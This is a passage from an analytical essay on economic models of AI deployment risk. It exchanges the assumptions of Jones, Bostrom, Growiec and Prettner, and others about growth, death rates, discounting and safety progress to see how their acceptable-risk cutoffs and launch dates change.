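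In Jones's model, the low discount rate triples the risk the planner would accept if the alternative were never having AI, but it makes the planner wait slightly longer when delay is possible. Suppose AI would halve the death rate without changing births, the starting risk is 20%, and safety work reduces that risk by 10% a year. With γ = 2 and Jones's usual discount rate, the planner waits almost 13 years and launches at a risk of 5.3%. With the low discount rate, the planner waits 14 years and launches at a risk of 4.6% (calculated from his welfare formula).

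Counting future generations favours caution if about as many people would live in the future without AI, or if AI can still arrive later and safety work is making it less dangerous. It favours accepting a large risk if refusing AI would permanently leave far fewer people and each person who would never be born counts in full.

The case for hurrying on behalf of future generations holds only if waiting threatens humanity's survival. If safety progress were 1% a year instead of 10%, a planner who followed Binder's rule and faced a 0.1% background hazard would launch at a calculated risk of 9% instead of 0.9%. The case for hurrying would be stronger if faster growth also made the world safer, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue, and weaker if safety research sped up.

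## What happens when the models are given each other's assumptions?

Changing the birth rate alone moved one of Jones's cutoffs from 91% to 3%. The models also use different figures for growth, death rates, discounting and safety research, so some of their recommendations may conflict only because of these figures. Putting one model's figures into another's formula shows which figures matter. Unless the text credits an author, the results of these substitutions are calculations from the published formulas.

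### Which inputs did anyone measure?

These are the main inputs. A dash means that the model doesn't use the input.

| Model | Utility curvature (γ) | Growth without and with AI | Death rate without and with AI | Risk of catastrophe | Discount rate | Safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, AI with an off switch | 1 to 3 | 0%, 10% | – | 1% or 2% a year | Cancels out | – |
| Jones, single launch | 1.01 to 3 | 2%, 10% or infinite | 1%, 1% or 0.5% | Solved for | 1% or −0.45%, minus births | – |
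| Houlden | 1.01 to 3 | 2%, 10% or 30% | – | 1% a year | 2% or 5% | 10% or 20% a year |
| Growiec and Prettner | 0.7 to 2 | 1.75%, mainly 20–30% | – | Solved for | 0.2% to 3% | – |
| Bostrom | 0 to 0.35, for years of life | – | 2.5%, 0.07% | 1% to 99%, once | 0% to 5% | 0% to 90% a year |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | 0 | 2%, 2.6% or 3.8% | – | 20% chance that a disaster is coming | 4% | – |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | 1.5 | 2% for all technology | – | 0.1% a year today | 2% | Bought with consumption |
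| Jones, safety spending | 2 | – | 40 years of life left | 1%, once | 1% | A year's GDP removes half of the removable risk |
| Gan | – | – | – | 75% over 18 months | – | Risk halves every 2.9 months at full effort |

The best-supported numbers describe the world without AI:

| Input | Where it comes from | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth without AI | US average over 150 years | Measured |
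| 40 years of life left | UN life expectancy minus the median age | Measured, roughly |
| A year of life worth 6 years of consumption | The $10 million value of a statistical life | Estimated from what people pay for safety |
| γ of 0.26 for years of life | Health-economics studies | Estimated |
| γ of 1 to 3 for consumption | Studies of ordinary financial risks | Estimated, but not for extinction |
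| Discount rates | Government practice and philosophical argument | Convention |
| 0.1% annual hazard today | Stern's review of climate economics | Borrowed judgement |
| 20% chance of a disaster | Twice the median answer of AI experts | Survey, adjusted |
| 75% risk at full speed | A worked example by the AI Futures Project | Judgement |
| AI's growth rate and effect on death rates | The modellers | Assumed |
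| Safety progress | The modellers | Assumed |

Bostrom takes the death rate after launch from life tables, but assumes that the rate for healthy 20-year-olds applies to everyone. Houlden does give a probability for 30% growth, citing Tom Davidson's tentative 2021 estimate of a 30% chance that growth exceeds 30% for at least ten years before 2100.

The assumptions about safety progress have the weakest support of all. The assumed rates range from zero in Jones's model to 94% a year in Gan's, a figure that is calculated from his halving time and applies if a lab puts all its computing power into safety.

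For scale, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

### Jones's cutoff with other models' numbers

In Jones's single-launch model with γ = 2, the planner accepts a one-time risk of up to 4.9% if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% and the death rate stays at 1%. Welfare is 7/r − 1/(r + g), where g is growth and r is the death rate plus 1%.

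Bostrom's death rates are 1/40 a year without AI and 1/1,400 with it, which makes r 3.5% without AI and 1.07% with it:

- Without AI: 7/0.035 − 1/(0.035 + 0.02) = 200 − 18 = 182
- With AI: 7/0.0107 − 1/(0.0107 + 0.10) = 653 − 9 = 644 (before rounding r)
- Risk cutoff: 1 − 182/644 = 72%

If AI lengthened lives this much but left growth at 2%, the cutoff would still be 71%, so almost all of the increase from 4.9% comes from longer lives.

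A background hazard also changes r. Houlden points out that a 1% annual chance of extinction has the same effect in these formulas as discounting the future by another 1% a year. Suppose that a world without AI faces an extinction hazard of 0.2% a year, and successful AI removes it:

- Without AI: 7/0.022 − 1/(0.022 + 0.02) = 318.2 − 23.8 = 294.4
- With AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7
- Risk cutoff: 1 − 294.4/341.7 = 13.8%

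The next table changes one input at a time, except in the row that combines longer lives with no extra growth.

| Change to Jones's inputs | Whose assumption | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Jones | 4.9% |
| Death rate falls from 2.5% to 0.07% | Bostrom | 72% |
| The same, but AI adds no growth | Bostrom, whose basic model omits income | 71% |
| AI removes a background hazard of 0.1% a year | Trammell and Aschenbrenner's current hazard | 9.6% |
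| AI removes a background hazard of 0.2% a year | Twice that hazard | 13.8% |
| A background hazard of 0.2% continues after launch | Twice that hazard | 5.0% |
| No growth without AI | Jones's simpler model | 12.2% |
| 4% growth without AI | Twice the historical rate | 2.4% |
| 30% growth with AI | Growiec and Prettner | 6.3% |
| 2.6% growth with AI | Acemoglu and Lensman | 1.0% |
| γ = 1.5 | Trammell and Aschenbrenner | 10% |
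| A year of life is worth 47,000 years of consumption | Growiec and Prettner | 0.0007% |

The 72% cutoff depends on Jones's fixed birth rate. If births fell enough to keep population growth the same, the cutoff would be about 6%, but a planner who counted only people alive today would still accept 57% (assuming a birth rate of 1%).

A background hazard raises the cutoff only if AI removes it. If the hazard stays, it shortens the future with or without AI, and the cutoff barely moves. Anyone who defends a risky launch by pointing to nuclear weapons therefore has to explain how AI would make nuclear war less likely.

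The 0.2% is probably too high for the other dangers. Shulman and Thornley use Toby Ord's estimates of 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war over a century, which add up to about 0.08% a year. That would give a cutoff of 8.7%, or less, since many nuclear wars would leave survivors who could rebuild.

Growth without AI matters about as much as these other dangers. Leaving it out, as Jones's simpler model does, would by itself raise the cutoff to 12.2%. The 4% case could describe a world that bans the most dangerous AI but keeps safer systems. If those safer systems doubled ordinary growth, the dangerous ones would add less, and the planner would refuse a 3% risk.

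More growth from AI raises the cutoff very little because utility has a ceiling, but the ceiling itself might rise. Houlden cites Trammell's 2023 point that new medicines, foods and devices may make an infinitely rich person's life better now than it could have been 1,000 years ago. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, Jones's cutoff would go from 4.9% to 17%. This is a serious weakness in the case for refusing AI at low risks, because people expect advanced AI to invent things that nobody can yet buy.

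Jones's planner refuses at a risk of 5%, the lower of the survey's medians, but accepts if even a small background hazard is removed. At 10%, removing a small hazard is not enough to change the planner's decision.

### Why do Growiec and Prettner accept so much less?

High curvature explains only part of the 0.001% cutoff that Growiec and Prettner report for γ = 2 and AI growth of 30%. This table keeps their growth and discount rates (1.75% growth without AI and 3% discounting) and changes the other two inputs separately:

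| Utility curvature | A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption | A year of life is worth 47,000 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 59% | 0.02% |
| γ = 2 | 7.8% | 0.001% |

Raising γ alone lowers the cutoff from 59% to 7.8%, and raising the value of life alone lowers it from 59% to 0.02%. In Growiec and Prettner's paper the two rise together, so both contribute to the drop in the published cutoffs, but the value of life contributes more.

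A value of 47,000 is hard to defend because, at average American consumption, it would make one year of life worth nearly $2 billion. With Jones's value of 6, their planner would accept the lower of the survey's medians and reject the higher.

Even with the value of 47,000, the planner refuses AI only if AI doesn't lengthen lives. Growiec and Prettner's formula leaves out ordinary deaths. If 1% of people died each year and AI halved that rate, their planner would accept a risk of up to 12.5%. With Bostrom's death rates, the cutoff would be 44%. Both figures count only people already alive and keep γ at 2. An enormous value of life makes extinction worse, but it also makes saving people from ordinary deaths more valuable in the same proportion, and only the gains from income become negligible.

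Longer lives are therefore the most effective way to overturn a refusal to launch in both papers, though that doesn't make them likely. A planner who expects AI to transform medicine and one who expects it only to raise incomes will disagree about launching, even if they agree on γ.

### Bostrom's launch date with Jones's death rates

The assumptions can also be swapped in the other direction. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the planner launches immediately if the risk is below (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after launch and r is now the continuous rate of safety progress. With progress of 10% a year, r is 0.105.

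Jones's more optimistic death rates, which fall from 1% to 0.5%, give a threshold of 0.005/0.115, or 4.3%, compared with 18.6% under Bostrom's own death rates. At a starting risk of 20%, switching from Bostrom's rates to Jones's lengthens the best wait from 0.7 years to 14.5 years.

| Death rate before launch | Death rate after launch | Launch at once if risk is below | Wait if risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
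| 2.5% | 0.07% | 18.6% | 0.7 years |
| 2.5% | 0.5% | 15.3% | 2.5 years |
| 1% | 0.07% | 8.0% | 8.6 years |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.3% | 14.5 years |

The death rate before launch has the greater effect because it determines how many people die during each year of waiting, whereas the rate after launch mainly changes the size of an already large benefit. The two also reinforce each other. Using either of Jones's figures alone leaves the threshold at 8% or more, but using both lowers it to about 4%.

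Today's actual death rate, about 0.8%, is closer to Jones's figure but will rise as the population ages. A model that followed people of different ages would probably give a wait between the two.

A background extinction hazard, which had a large effect on Jones's cutoff, has little effect on Bostrom's threshold. Adding a hazard of 0.2% a year raises the threshold only from 18.6% to 19.9%, because 2.5% of people already die each year.

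The formula can also show how slow safety progress would have to be to justify launching at once:

| Risk of launching now | Bostrom's death rates | Jones's death rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Below 37% a year | Below 8.6% a year |
| 10% | Below 20% a year | Below 3.9% a year |
| 20% | Below 9.2% a year | Below 1.5% a year |

These limits are more useful than a single launch date because nobody knows how fast safety work will progress. At a 10% risk and with Jones's death rates, a planner should wait if they expect a year of safety work to remove at least a twentieth of that risk. With Bostrom's death rates, the work would have to remove at least a fifth of it.

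If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, even Bostrom's planner would never launch at a risk above 0.8%. The planner would wait about 13 months if the risk started at 20%, and about 19 months if it started at Gan's 75%. So a planner with Bostrom's ethics and death rates can still want a pause of more than a year if safety research works that well.

Jones's utility function would also weaken one of Bostrom's reasons for hurrying. In several of his tables, Bostrom assumes that life after launch is twice as good. With γ = 2 and a year of life worth six years of consumption, even infinite consumption would raise utility only from 6 to 7, making life a sixth better. With logarithmic utility, making life twice as good would take about 400 times today's consumption.

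With 3% discounting, safety progress of 10% a year and a risk of 20%, Bostrom's planner launches at once if life becomes twice as good, but waits 1.1 years if life becomes only a sixth better. Better health, companionship or new kinds of experience might still double the quality of life, but the case for an early launch would then rest on those rather than on economic growth.

### Do Jones and Bostrom disagree once they face the same choice?

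Bostrom's 18.6% allows the planner to wait, and Jones's 4.9% doesn't. Adding that option to Jones's model makes a direct comparison possible. In this table, γ is 2 and AI growth is 10% in Jones's model, and each entry is the highest risk at which a planner would launch immediately:

| Model and choice | Death rate falls from 1% to 0.5% | Death rate falls from 2.5% to 0.07% |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, now or never | 29% | 72% |
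| Bostrom, now or never | 50% | 97% |
| Jones, with the option to wait | 5.2% | 18% |
| Bostrom, with the option to wait | 4.3% | 19% |

With the same death rates and the same 10% safety progress, the two planners nearly agree. They agree even though Jones counts everyone, discounts the future and includes economic growth, while Bostrom's basic model counts years of life for existing people and does neither of the other two. (The agreement depends on Jones's fixed birth rate.)

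The gap in the now-or-never rows comes mostly from discounting. If Bostrom's planner also discounted the future by 1% a year, the cutoffs would be 25% and 69%, close to Jones's.

The option to wait makes a large difference even if AI doesn't change death rates. With that option, Jones's planner launches immediately only if the risk is below 1.6%, instead of 4.9%. Jones's yes-or-no test would accept a 4% risk and reject a 20% risk, but a planner who can wait delays the launch in both cases. Starting from 4%, the planner waits 11 years and launches once the risk has fallen to 1.2%. Starting from 20%, the planner waits 30 years and launches at about 0.8%.

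### What do growth and safety spending look like after an exchange?

Under the planner's policy in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, humanity has a 65% chance of surviving. If AI raised the growth of every technology from 2% to 10%, as in Jones's model, and policy at each level of technology stayed the same, humanity would spend a fifth as long at each dangerous level. Its chance of survival would rise to 92%. A planner who cared only about long-run survival would accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 29% to get this faster growth.

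Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, assumes that humanity is certain to survive without AI. Under that assumption, the same planner would accept no risk at all. The 29%, which like the 65% is not a forecast, comes entirely from dangers that exist without AI and from the assumption that AI would speed up protective technologies as much as harmful ones.

Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) makes Jones's planner far more willing to use AI, but it makes catastrophe certain in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Evidence that γ is close to 1 would therefore support taking more risks for growth but undermine the idea that growth leads to safety.

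The long lives Bostrom assumes justify a risky launch when the alternative is never launching, but they also increase what people lose if it fails, which strengthens the case for spending on safety. At a 1% discount rate, having 1,400 years left instead of 40 makes remaining life worth about 3.3 times as much. In Jones's spending model, that raises the best safety budget from 15.8% to 28% of GDP a year. If the model is corrected to count the cost of all ten years of spending, the budget rises from zero to about 3.6%.

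### What can an exchange of numbers not show?

Swapping assumptions shows how much a model's recommendation changes, but it can't show which numbers are right. A recommendation that depends on death rates after superintelligence will stay uncertain for as long as those rates are uncertain.

The size of each effect also depends on the other inputs. With γ = 2, Bostrom's death rates raise Jones's cutoff from 4.9% to 72%, and extra growth contributes almost nothing to the increase. With logarithmic utility, the same death rates raise it from 36% to 87%, but without extra growth it would reach only 74%. The increase can't be divided into separate shares for longer lives and higher income, because a longer life is worth more if people keep getting richer and still value the extra income.

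Some inputs have the same symbol but measure different things, so we can't learn anything about AI by swapping their values. Bostrom's γ describes how people value extra years of life, and Jones's describes how they value extra consumption. Putting Bostrom's 0.26 into Jones's formula would make welfare with AI infinite and every risk short of certainty acceptable. Putting Jones's 2 into Bostrom's formula would make immediate death infinitely bad, so the planner would never launch immediately, however small the risk.

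Other exchanges are impossible because the models offer different choices. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner protects some sectors by keeping AI out of them, which wouldn't help against a catastrophe that killed everyone. The planner in Jones's spending model can't refuse AI, so that model has no cutoff to compare. Gan's regulator looks for rules that would work as promised at every level of safety productivity the regulator can't rule out, so the result is a minimum productivity rather than a best launch date.

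The comparison between Jones and Bostrom suggests that these differences in the planner's options can matter more than any of the numbers. Allowing Jones's planner to wait changed the recommendation at both 4% and 20%, with utility, growth and death rates unchanged.

### Which assumption carries each verdict?

Where a row names two assumptions, the verdict needs both.

| Model and verdict | Assumption that carries it | Change that would reverse it |
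|---|---|---|
| Jones, off switch: use AI at a 1% annual hazard, refuse it at 2% | Growth of 10% against a year of life worth 6 years of consumption | At 5% growth, refuse at 1% too; with a year of life worth 4.5, accept at 2% |
| Jones, single launch: refuse above 4.9% with γ = 2 | A utility ceiling, and no change in death rates | AI halves the death rate: accept up to 29% |
| Jones, single launch: accept up to 29% | Only AI can lengthen lives, and births don't fall | Ordinary medicine achieves the same as soon: refuse above 4.3% |
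| Growiec and Prettner: accept almost no risk with γ = 2 | A very high value of life, and no change in death rates | A year of life worth 6 years of consumption: accept up to 7.8% |
| Bostrom: launch within months at a 20% risk | A high death rate before launch, and no weight on humanity's survival for its own sake | Jones's death rates: wait 14.5 years |
| Houlden: pause before using AI | The hazard falls during the pause | No fall in the hazard: start at once |
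| Acemoglu and Lensman: adopt over decades | Irreversible damage larger than a sector's output | Every sector can switch back: adopt once AI is more productive |
| Gans: adopt early and widely | People learn about harms only through use | Lab tests reveal the harms of an irreversible AI: hold it back |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner: faster growth lowers risk | Existing technology is dangerous, and later technology or policy makes it safer | A safe standstill, or risk that rises steeply with speed |
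| Jones, safety spending: spend 15.8% of GDP a year at a 1% risk | Effective spending, and a cost that covers one year of ten | Charge for all ten years: spend nothing |
| Gan: a risk ceiling and a 12-month limit on delay are compatible | Productive safety research | Productivity below 57% of his figure: no policy can keep both |
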